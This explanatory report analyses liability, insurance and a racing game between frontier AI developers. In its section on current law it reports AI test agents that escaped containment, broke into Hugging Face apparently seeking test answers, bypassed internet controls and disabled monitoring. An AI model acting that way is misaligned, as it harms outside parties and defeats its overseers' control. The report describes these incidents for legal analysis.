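# Liability and insurance as ways to coordinate competing AI developers

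## Why AI developers race and what making them pay could change

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused to others. For example, a driver who backs into a neighbour's fence must pay to repair it. Insurance is a contract in which one party takes on another's possible losses for a fee, so that a family whose house burns down gets the money to rebuild it. Both can also encourage care before an accident, because people who expect to pay for damage have a reason to avoid causing it. In recent years lawyers, economists and AI researchers have proposed applying both to frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

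Two worries motivate the proposals. One is that a serious AI accident would do a great deal of harm to third parties, people who are neither the company's customers nor bound to it by contract, like a pedestrian hit by a delivery van. The other is that developers are racing, and each may skimp on safety because it expects its rivals to.

### How careful companies end up hurrying

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then researchers at OpenAI, gave an early statement of the racing problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They counted an AI system as responsibly developed if its risks are at levels most people would tolerate and the evidence for that judgment is good enough. Meeting this standard takes time, as well as money for testing, data and research. A company may have to hold back a finished system until it has shown that the system is safe, or drop a lucrative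 project.

AI developers have reason to hurry if whoever comes first gains an advantage that latecomers cannot easily win back. Customers dislike switching, and the early leader gets first pick of scarce chips, data and researchers. Suppose one company trims its testing to ship sooner. Its chances of leading go up and everyone else's go down. The others can accept this or trim their own testing. If they all trim, they finish in roughly the same order as they would have otherwise, but every system is more dangerous. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem because everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. The press usually calls it a prisoner's dilemma.

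AI developers can end up racing even if none of them is callous. Askell and her co-authors believed that many AI companies would like to take risks closer to the level society would choose, but a company that slows down alone may lose ground to a less careful one. Developers could agree on a minimum safety standard and still compete on everything else.

The argument assumes that being first is worth a good deal, which the 2019 paper admits may be false. In plenty of markets it isn't, since the follower copies the leader's research and avoids the leader's mistakes. Competition can also improve some kinds of safety. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that a chatbot that makes things up annoys paying customers, so rivalry pushes companies to fix it. But work on preventing rare catastrophes brings no dependable advantage over competitors, and a start-up that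 is burning through its investors' money feels the threat of falling behind much more vividly than that of a disaster that may never come. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has a stake in the conclusion, but the distinction is sensible, and it narrows the problem mostly to the kinds of safety that customers don't notice.

### The race in 2026

By 2026 people inside the companies were describing the problem in similar terms. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the need to slow down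 with White House officials. In September the heads of several rival companies called for slower development within a day or so of each other. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin thought these leaders still saw a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would slow without some assurance that the other would not take advantage. Investors were also pushing against a slowdown, and AI stocks fell that week.

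A developer that says "We would slow down if the others did" gives up nothing by saying so and has an excuse not to slow down. Some critics also suspect that the government intervention the companies invite would mainly protect those already in the lead, as *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes.

Anthropic's change to its own safety policy is better evidence, because the company gave up a public promise. The 2023 policy had committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the main justification was a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all the developers do and a company that slowed by itself would fall behind. Semafor's *Anthropic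 eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

Yet the same episode shows that the pressure has limits. Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of its original one, and that it had put one demanding set of safeguards in place alone, at reasonable cost. It doubted that it could do the same at the next levels up. In November, it also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for other developers. So developers do sometimes hold back alone, at least when they would not lose too much by it. How much they would lose depends partly on how close their rivals are, and they are close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes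 an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Outside experts also take the race seriously. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 specialists on 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Over three rounds, participants saw one another's reasoning and could revise their answers. Competitive dynamics tied for the most severe risk, at 3.49 on a five-point scale. On average, the panel gave a 16.6% chance that racing would lead to a catastrophe, meaning something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. These figures are averaged opinions, and there is no track record of such events to check them against.

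### Two jobs for a payment mechanism

Racing and indifference to outsiders are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. A factory with no competitors may still dump its waste in the river because the damage falls on people downstream. The remedy there is to charge the factory for the damage. Two fishing crews may both put to sea in a gale because the first boat back gets the best price, even though both would rather stay in harbour and only the crews are in danger. Each crew needs some assurance that the other will stay in port.

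Frontier developers plausibly need both. In the panel's view, users and the general public are most exposed to AI risks, while developers, governments and standards bodies carry most of the responsibility for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues conclude that incentives are misaligned. The more familiar purpose of a payment mechanism is to correct this by making each firm take into account the harm it causes. A company that expects to pay for injuries to strangers can save money by running a safety test that prevents them.

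Liability for harm can also make a race less intense. Drug companies gain a lot from getting to market early, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum standard of safety. Liability contributes by reducing what a company gains from cutting corners to get ahead, and by making all the companies worse off if they all cut corners.

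It is less clear whether that would be enough here, because the amount a developer might owe has to be significant compared with what it could gain by winning. Trout asks whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of a major accident. Trout's gut answer is no, though that is only an intuition. The article treats competition as a distortion separate from a company's inability to pay. Askell and her co-authors had a related doubt. If AI advances in a sudden leap, or just very fast, a developer might gain an enormous lead long before any court could hold it to account, and a court can do little about a catastrophe that has already happened. They thought safety measures taken in advance might then work better than payment afterwards.

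Liability and insurance can also help firms trust that their rivals will hold back, though this role is less familiar. According to the 2019 paper, a company is more likely to cooperate the more confident it is that others will, the more it gains if everyone does, and the less it loses by being careful alone. It is also more likely to cooperate if it would gain little by being careless while its rivals are careful, and if it expects a bad result when nobody is careful. Confidence in others is a belief and the other factors are payoffs, but each affects the other. A developer that knows its competitor faces a large bill for recklessness has some reason to expect that competitor to be careful.

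That reason is limited, though, because a developer cannot easily see what its rivals are doing. Much of the important work happens on models that the public has never used, and Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until release. A rule that only makes developers pay damages after accidents does not address this problem, but an arrangement that included inspections might. An insurer that inspected every developer and charged the careless ones more would know things that developers do not know about each other, and they might be able to infer some of this from its prices. Companies that had to cover one another's damages would also have a reason to monitor each other. Using liability and insurance to make developers more visible to their rivals is a more ambitious goal than making them pay for accidents, and its effectiveness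 is harder to support with evidence.

### Why look to private mechanisms at all

The obvious alternative is for governments to set and enforce safety rules. California, New York and the European Union have begun to do so, and now require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But Anthropic complained in February 2026 that government action on AI safety "has moved slowly". Amodei made the same complaint later that year, saying that AI can go from a curiosity to something that changes the world in the several years Congress can take to act. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* put the early policy steps at least a year behind the technology.

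AI is hard to regulate because it changes quickly and the people who understand the systems best work for the companies. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls this combination the pacing problem. For example, regulators might require safety audits for every model above a certain size, but by the time the rule is in force, developers may have learned to build equally dangerous models that are small enough to be exempt. Companies can also avoid rules they dislike by moving to another country, as Askell and her co-authors observed.

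A duty to pay for harm ages better, since it does not specify a model size or a test. It leaves the company, which knows most, to work out how to avoid the harm. An insurer can likewise change its prices and conditions at each renewal without waiting for a legislature. And companies can start on some arrangements by themselves. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like to see developers begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. (The statement itself asks for government support and mentions neither liability nor insurance.)

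Liability and insurance are only partly private, however. Courts have to enforce a duty to pay, and Friedman concedes that his proposal would have no effect if courts rarely found developers liable. Trout expects the most useful kind of insurance to appear only if the law requires it. Like regulators, insurers are outsiders, and they may understand the models no better.

### The basic terms and the four instruments

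Liability comes in two main forms. Under negligence, people are liable for harm they cause only if they took less than reasonable care. A shopkeeper who leaves a spill on the floor all afternoon pays for a customer's broken wrist, but one who mopped it up promptly probably does not. Under strict liability, they are liable even if they took reasonable care. In many places, a dog's owner pays for a bite even if the dog was on a lead and had never bitten anyone. The choice matters a good deal for AI because negligence requires someone to decide what counts as reasonable care in building a system that even its makers do not fully understand.

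A car policy illustrates most of the insurance terms. The premium is what the driver pays for the policy, say $900 a year. The deductible is the part of a loss that the driver pays first; with a deductible of $500, the insurer pays $2,500 of a $3,000 repair. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay, so a driver with a limit of $100,000 who causes $150,000 of injuries still owes $50,000. An exclusion is a kind of loss the policy doesn't cover, such as a crash while the driver was carrying paying passengers. Reinsurance is insurance for insurers. For example, a firm that insures every car in a town prone to hail pays a larger firm to cover part of the losses from a severe storm.

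Moral hazard is the drop in care that can follow when someone else bears the loss, as when a driver with full theft cover stops locking the car. It is the usual objection to using insurance for safety, since a developer with generous cover might become more reckless. Trout notes that this risk grows with the policy limit. Insurers counter it with deductibles, inspections, and premiums that depend on how the customer behaves, and they sometimes refuse cover altogether.

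Four instruments put these pieces together in different ways:

- Individual liability makes each developer pay for the harm that its own systems cause.
- Bought insurance moves part of that bill to an outside insurer, which charges a premium and may attach conditions.
- A mutual is an insurer that the developers own together, so that one member's disaster costs the other members money.
- Shared liability, or a common fund, makes the rest of the industry help pay for damage that the responsible company cannot cover.

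## What AI developers can be made to pay for today

No US federal statute determines who pays when an AI system causes harm. Victims mostly have to rely on tort law, the largely judge-made rules under which people sue over car crashes and surgical errors. These rules vary by state, and judges have had little chance to apply them to frontier models.

An incident in July 2026 shows how awkward the fit can be. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to California, about 700 agents took part and the attack lasted roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers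 to the test. They accessed five customer datasets, but the company found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

Hugging Face had not hired these agents, which OpenAI was running in its own tests rather than for a paying user. If Hugging Face wanted OpenAI to pay for investigating the attack, repairing its systems and reassuring its customers, it could claim negligence, product liability or strict liability for dangerous activities, but it would run into problems with each.

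### Negligence

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused damage of a kind that courts compensate. A cyclist whose leg was broken by a driver who was texting can usually prove all of this fairly easily.

The victim of an AI system has to say what a reasonably careful developer would have done differently. Courts often look at what the rest of the industry does, which is a worrying standard if the whole industry is racing, but they don't have to accept common practice as careful enough. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast, even though few other tugs carried them. So OpenAI would not have a complete defence if it said that its rivals have the same problem. Boone (2026) reports in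 *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company's spokesman made a similar argument, complaining that the state was singling OpenAI out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

Causation is often harder to prove. The victim must show that the harm would not have happened if the developer had taken proper care, for example by running a particular test, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Courts can order the company to hand over documents, so the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for AI, overstates the difficulty when it calls this "an impossible burden". Still, going through the documents takes money and expert help, and even the engineers may not know why a model did what it did. Hugging Face would be better placed than most victims, because in August OpenAI published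 a report acknowledging that its models had bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

A developer can also blame somebody else. If a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the developer can argue that the criminal's choice was the real cause, and the victim then has to show that the developer should have foreseen such misuse. In the Hugging Face case there was no criminal to blame, but a developer might blame the agents. In California, since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

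The biggest obstacle for Hugging Face is probably the kind of loss it suffered. Courts are generally reluctant to make a careless stranger pay for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without injury or property damage. Suppose a builder hits a gas main and the police close the street for a week. The builder must pay the neighbour whose kitchen was destroyed in the explosion, but usually not the café that lost a week's customers. Judges worry that liability would otherwise have no clear limit. Hugging Face could argue that the intrusion damaged its computers or data, but much of its loss was presumably staff time. This is a serious gap for AI, because a cyberattack can cost many companies a lot of money without damaging anything a court would recognise as property.

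Laws against hacking may not fill the gap. The main federal one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets some victims sue, but it targets intentional break-ins and rules out lawsuits over negligently designed software. Nobody at OpenAI has admitted to intending the break-in. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents at all.

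### Product liability

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in what it sells. If a bottle of lemonade explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the injured customer does not have to prove that the factory was careless. But when the complaint is about the product's design rather than a flaw in a single unit, American courts commonly ask whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. The victim then faces most of the difficulties of proving negligence. For example, they might have to show that OpenAI could have trained a model to be less manipulative without making it much less useful.

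It is also unclear when software counts as a product. Courts have often treated it as a service, and a chatbot's answers look more like speech than like a physical product. Lawyers try to get around this by suing over the chatbot's design instead of its words. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide following conversations with ChatGPT, his parents sued OpenAI over "features intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency" (EconoFact, *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?*, 2026). The plaintiffs in a case against Tesla had an easier time because the software was part of a physical product, a car. In 2025 a Florida jury found the company partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its driving software and awarded more than $240 million.

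Several companies may contribute to one AI product. For example, a frontier developer sells access to a model, a start-up turns it into a medical assistant, and a clinic gives the assistant to patients. If the assistant recommends a lethal dose, each company can blame the others. A draft bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), written for state legislatures to copy, would treat the frontier developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability, which lets the patient's family collect the whole sum from any one of the responsible companies and leaves the companies to settle the split among themselves. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider factors such as its safety protocols and pre-release testing.

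None of this would help Hugging Face much. Bystanders can sue over defective products, but product liability applies to products that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI was still testing. A developer may well run its most dangerous experiments before it has anything to sell.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Courts apply strict liability to a short list of dangerous activities, such as demolishing buildings with explosives. According to the most recent Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

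Strict liability would help people harmed by AI because they would not have to show what a careful developer would have done, though they would still have to prove that the AI caused the harm. Chatbots are probably too common to qualify, but a test in which hundreds of agents practise hacking is a better candidate. If OpenAI argues that no lab knows how to prevent such incidents, it weakens a negligence claim but strengthens the case for strict liability, because the argument implies that reasonable care isn't enough.

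But this rule, too, covers only physical harm, and Hugging Face suffered none. A court would also have to be willing to add AI to the list. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), another model bill, would have legislatures do this instead, making developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from frontier models on the grounds that building them is an "ultra-hazardous activity".

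### What California wants from OpenAI

State governments can also sue under other laws. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's foundation and main company under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a whole community shares, such as the right to clean air or a clear road. The state therefore doesn't need to prove what Hugging Face lost.

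Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments badly and misled the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua, the state says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the July attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says that since the attack it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

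California is asking a court to make OpenAI change its practices, return money it obtained improperly, and surrender any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, they would owe $400,000. If the court instead counted a violation for each of, say, ten million Californians who relied on a misleading safety statement, they would owe $50 billion. A judge is unlikely to order anything close to $50 billion, but with a range this wide, a developer can know little in advance about what it would owe. Penalties go to the state, so they would not cover Hugging Face's costs.

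Unfortunately, developers could conclude from the case that publishing less gives their opponents less to quote. Boone notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports, including one that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. But California is also attacking OpenAI over incidents it did not disclose, so withholding information is risky too, at least once investigators start asking questions.

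Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the ten counts include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and that the complaint cites both Raine's death and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General blames the harm on OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race and amass large fortunes". If a court accepted that argument, evidence that a company had rushed to beat its rivals could count against it.

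### Europe's new rules

European consumers have been able to claim compensation for defective products since 1985, and the EU updated the rules in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into their own laws by that date. If a state is late, victims there generally can't use the directive itself against a private company.

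Victims still have to show that a product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult. This helps victims when the company holds the evidence. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses.

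Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it. The models would also have had to be on the market for it to apply.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped companies as well. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove fault when an AI system harmed them, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Since then, incidents with AI agents have revived the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps left by its withdrawal, amid a growing debate about who is responsible for harm during testing. The Parliament is divided. In October, a Green member objected that nobody would call an exploding phone charger innovative (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash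 over AI liability rules*).

### What American politicians are proposing

The Trump administration supports liability, partly as an alternative to regulation. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the surest way to make AI safe was to hold its creators liable for what they build. Wright (2026), in *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*, reports that Bessent was warning Congress against exempting AI companies from liability. Later that month Bessent said the government would not be a "liability shield" for these companies (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

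Supporting liability in general is easier than saying who should pay. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects the Trump administration's approach to lead to fights over that question. Senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

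Two federal bills from 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would class AI systems as products and let victims sue over them under federal law. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish enough about how the systems work. Other proposals would give developers legal protection in exchange for certification by a private body.

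The states have been cautious. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of legislation up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had stalled, while modest ones that match existing industry practice had become law. Amodei counts the laws that Anthropic supported in California, New York and Illinois as transparency measures, though the information they require developers to publish may help a victim's lawyer.

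Congress could also take liability away, because most tort law is state law and federal law can override it. ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, argues that any federal AI law should preserve people's existing claims, and that complying with it should not give a company immunity.

Anthropic has taken the same position in almost the same words. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote that compliance with a federal regime should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. (A safe harbor protects a company from lawsuits if it takes certain steps.) The company also said that federal law should not displace claims under state statutes or common law (law made by judges).

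In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a response from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that its risk thresholds would not absolve companies of liability. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, thought the federal standard in the draft was too weak to justify overriding state law at all. Cimino's assurance was also narrower than the June framework, since he mentioned common law but not liability under state statutes, and California's main claim against OpenAI rests on a statute. However, he also said that the draft resolved ambiguities in the states' favour and that Anthropic would revise the wording to match its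 framework.

Anthropic has mostly defended existing liability rather than asking for more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for AI legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing the frontier.

### How contracts move the bill

Developers can shift much of their liability by contract. Software contracts commonly cap what the seller must pay if things go wrong, often at the past year's fees. Suppose a start-up pays a developer $200,000 a year for a model and uses it in a bookkeeping agent that loses $5 million of the start-up's money. Under such a cap, the developer pays at most $200,000, even if the model caused the loss.

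An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's legal bills and damages. A developer might promise to protect its customers if a novelist sues them over text the model produced, and the customers might in turn promise to protect the developer if their use of the model hurts someone. The Future of Life Institute complains that frontier developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model. Companies further down the chain can do the same to their own customers. ActuIA reports, for example, that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses from its AI agent.

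Contractual caps on a developer's liability aren't necessarily bad. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) would let developers, intermediaries and users divide most liability among themselves as they like. A business that accepts a low cap can ask for a lower price, and if it knows enough about the model, it can judge whether the deal is worth it. The proposal makes an exception for harm to third parties, because they had no chance to negotiate.

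A contract between a developer and a start-up cannot take away a stranger's right to sue the developer, but an indemnity in the contract may let the developer recover the damages from the start-up. If it does, the developer has less reason to prevent accidents, even though it understands the model better than anyone else in the chain. The start-up can only reimburse what it can afford, however, so the developer would still pay most of the damages from a very large accident. If an agent escapes from a developer's own test, as in July, there is no customer to recover damages from.

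### Should liability go further?

Legal scholars Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold think liability is well suited to AI because nobody knows how dangerous AI will be. A regulator has to choose safety measures in advance and impose their costs on everyone, which requires broad agreement that the danger is real. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated should object less to liability than to regulation, since it expects to pay only if harm occurs. The amount it owes rises with the damage, and courts decide after the event, when they know more.

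Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon tax, which makes polluters pay for the damage they do. Governments can tax carbon because they can measure it, but they cannot measure the risk from an AI model in advance. Weil and Arnold expect that it will usually be possible to trace harm back to a particular system afterwards. The Hugging Face attack could be traced this way, but it may be harder to trace an AI-written scam or a virus that someone designed with help from several chatbots.

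They also think that insurance depends on liability. A developer that never expects to pay for harm to strangers has no reason to buy cover for it. If the law forced it to buy cover anyway, the price would not reflect how dangerous its systems were, because the insurer would rarely have to pay out. For the same reason Weil and Arnold oppose giving companies a safe harbor in return for fairly light duties such as publishing reports. Those companies would have little incentive to do anything the law didn't spell out. (For risks too large to insure, Weil has separately proposed punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss.)

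Supporters of strict liability want to go further. Desai argues in *'Strict liability'* that it would move risk from the public to the companies seeking fortunes from AI.

Courts are slow, which is one good reason for doubt. The crash in the Tesla case happened in 2019, and the jury reached its verdict in 2025. Amodei points out that AI models took only four years to go from barely being able to program to writing most of the leading companies' code. At that speed, a ruling on what counted as reasonable care could concern a system that nobody has used for years. The prospect of paying damages still matters, but a developer may give less weight to damages that its successors will have to pay.

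Most lawsuits also end in settlements, and other companies learn little from them about what the law requires. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers who accused it of infringing their copyright, the largest copyright settlement in history. The settlement showed that copying books could be expensive, but as EconoFact observes, it did not resolve the underlying legal question. From a settlement over a safety failure, other companies might not even learn which precaution the developer should have taken.

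Liability could also hold back useful work. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Both effects are plausible. A developer that gives its model away has no revenue to pay for damage and little control over how people use it. A developer that sells to hospitals may prefer to run the medical service itself if it has to pay for their mistakes. Weil and Arnold answer that excessive litigation is a bigger worry in some fields than in others. In medicine, patients often get worse even when everyone does a good job, so there will be many false accusations. Catastrophes are rare and hard to mistake for bad luck. This is a decent argument for starting with strict liability for catastrophes, though companies are also least likely to be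 able to pay for those.

Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, thinks AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but objects that some opponents of regulation now present liability as a reason not to regulate. That conclusion doesn't follow, because drug companies face both lawsuits and regulators, and a safety rule can help a court decide what a careful company would have done.

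### What a developer can expect to pay

The largest sums so far have little to do with the dangers of frontier AI that worry people most. Anthropic's $1.5 billion was for copyright claims, and Tesla's $240 million was for a car crash. OpenAI faces claims over suicides, a shooting and misleading statements about safety, any of which could become expensive. A victim of an accident like the one at Hugging Face may be able to collect almost nothing in damages.

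A developer deciding how much to spend on safety would multiply the chance of an accident by what it expects to pay if one happens. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year that agents escape from a test and cost other companies $500 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If courts compensate only 40% of those kinds of losses, and the victims have an even chance of winning, the developer's expected damages are $2 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk entirely for $5 million a year would save $5 million overall, but it would leave the developer $3 million worse off. This example omits legal fees, government penalties and lost customers, which would narrow the gap between the total harm and the developer's own expected losses.

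California's request for court orders could matter more than the damages. If a judge made OpenAI improve its containment before running such tests again, the company would lose time, and in a race that time may be worth more to it than $2 million.

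## When liability slows a race and when it does not

A small game with invented numbers shows how high damages would have to be to slow a race. The amounts are in millions of dollars, but only their proportions matter.

Two equally capable firms are racing to build the same AI system, and each decides whether to be careful or fast. The winner earns 100 and the loser earns nothing. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one is fast, it has a 75% chance. The winner then releases its system, which has a 2% chance of causing 400 in harm to outsiders if the winner was careful and a 12% chance if it was fast. The expected harm is therefore 8 if the winner was careful and 48 if it was fast.

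| What the firms choose | Winner pays nothing | Winner pays 20% of the harm | Winner pays all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful: each firm expects | 50 | 49.2 | 46 |
| One fast, one careful: the fast firm expects | 75 | 67.8 | 39 |
| One fast, one careful: the careful firm expects | 25 | 24.6 | 23 |
| Both fast: each firm expects | 50 | 45.2 | 26 |

If the winner pays nothing for harm to outsiders, a firm does better by being fast whatever its rival does. Against a careful rival it expects 75 instead of 50, and against a fast one 50 instead of 25. So both hurry. Each still has an even chance of winning, as it would if both were careful, but the expected harm to outsiders rises from 8 to 48.

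The developer in the previous section's example expected to pay for a fifth of the harm it caused. At that rate, each firm still does better by hurrying, whether its rival is fast or careful. But the race now hurts the firms too, since each expects 45.2 when both are fast and 49.2 when both are careful. They are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. A little liability gives both firms a reason to want the race to stop, and perhaps to support a rule that would stop it, but neither has a reason to slow down alone.

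Under full liability, a firm with a careful rival now does better by being careful too, because it expects 46 instead of 39. But a firm with a fast rival still does slightly better by being fast, with 26 instead of 23. It is therefore stable for both firms to be careful or for both to be fast, since neither gains by changing its choice alone. The firms no longer have to race, but they may still do so if each expects the other to.

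Each firm's choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do. With full liability, a careful firm gains 7 if its rival is careful and loses 3 if its rival is fast. Being careful is the better choice if the firm thinks there is at least a 30% chance its rival will be careful.

### How much the winner has to pay

Suppose the winner pays a share *s* of the harm, so that it expects to pay 8*s* if it was careful and 48*s* if it was fast. When both firms are careful, each expects half of 100 − 8*s*, which is 50 − 4*s*. A firm that breaks away and hurries expects three quarters of 100 − 48*s*, which is 75 − 36*s*. Staying careful is at least as good if

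50 − 4*s* ≥ 75 − 36*s*, so *s* ≥ 25/32, or about 78%.

Against a fast rival, a careful firm expects 25 − 2*s* and a fast one expects 50 − 24*s*. Being careful is at least as good if

25 − 2*s* ≥ 50 − 24*s*, so *s* ≥ 25/22, or about 114%.

Below 78%, both firms race. Between 78% and 114%, they may both race or both be careful. Above 114%, each firm does best by being careful, whatever its rival does.

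A firm might have to pay for more than all of the harm it causes before liability slows it down, because hurrying also takes some of its rival's chance of winning. In this game, that gain is worth 25 to the firm and nothing to society, because somebody would have won the 100 anyway. Damages equal to the harm make the firm pay for what it does to outsiders, but not for what it takes from its rival. Punitive damages could in principle make up the difference.

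Other numbers give quite different thresholds:

| Change to the example | Share of harm needed for mutual care to be stable | Share needed for care to be best against a fast rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 114% |
| Winning is worth 200 instead of 100 | 156% | 227% |
| A fast firm beats a careful one 90% of the time | 102% | 172% |
| A fast firm beats a careful one 60% of the time | 40% | 48% |
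| A fast winner causes harm 24% of the time | 37% | 54% |
| Only a fast winner has to pay | 69% | 104% |

The value of winning matters most here. If it is above 128, both firms race even under full liability. Trout doubts that Altman and Musk would change course over $20 billion, which amounts to guessing that the real prize is very large. Liability works better when hurrying is more dangerous, because a fast firm is then liable for more harm.

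The last row resembles a negligence rule, under which a careful firm owes no damages. This rule needs slightly lower damages than strict liability to slow the race, but only if courts can reliably tell a careful firm from a fast one.

All these figures assume that the winner can actually pay 400 after earning 100, which many firms could not.

### When a disaster would ruin the companies too

In the example, an accident costs the firms nothing except damages. In most formal models of AI races, however, a disaster would hurt every competitor. That ought to make competitors careful even without liability, but whether it does depends on the details of the model.

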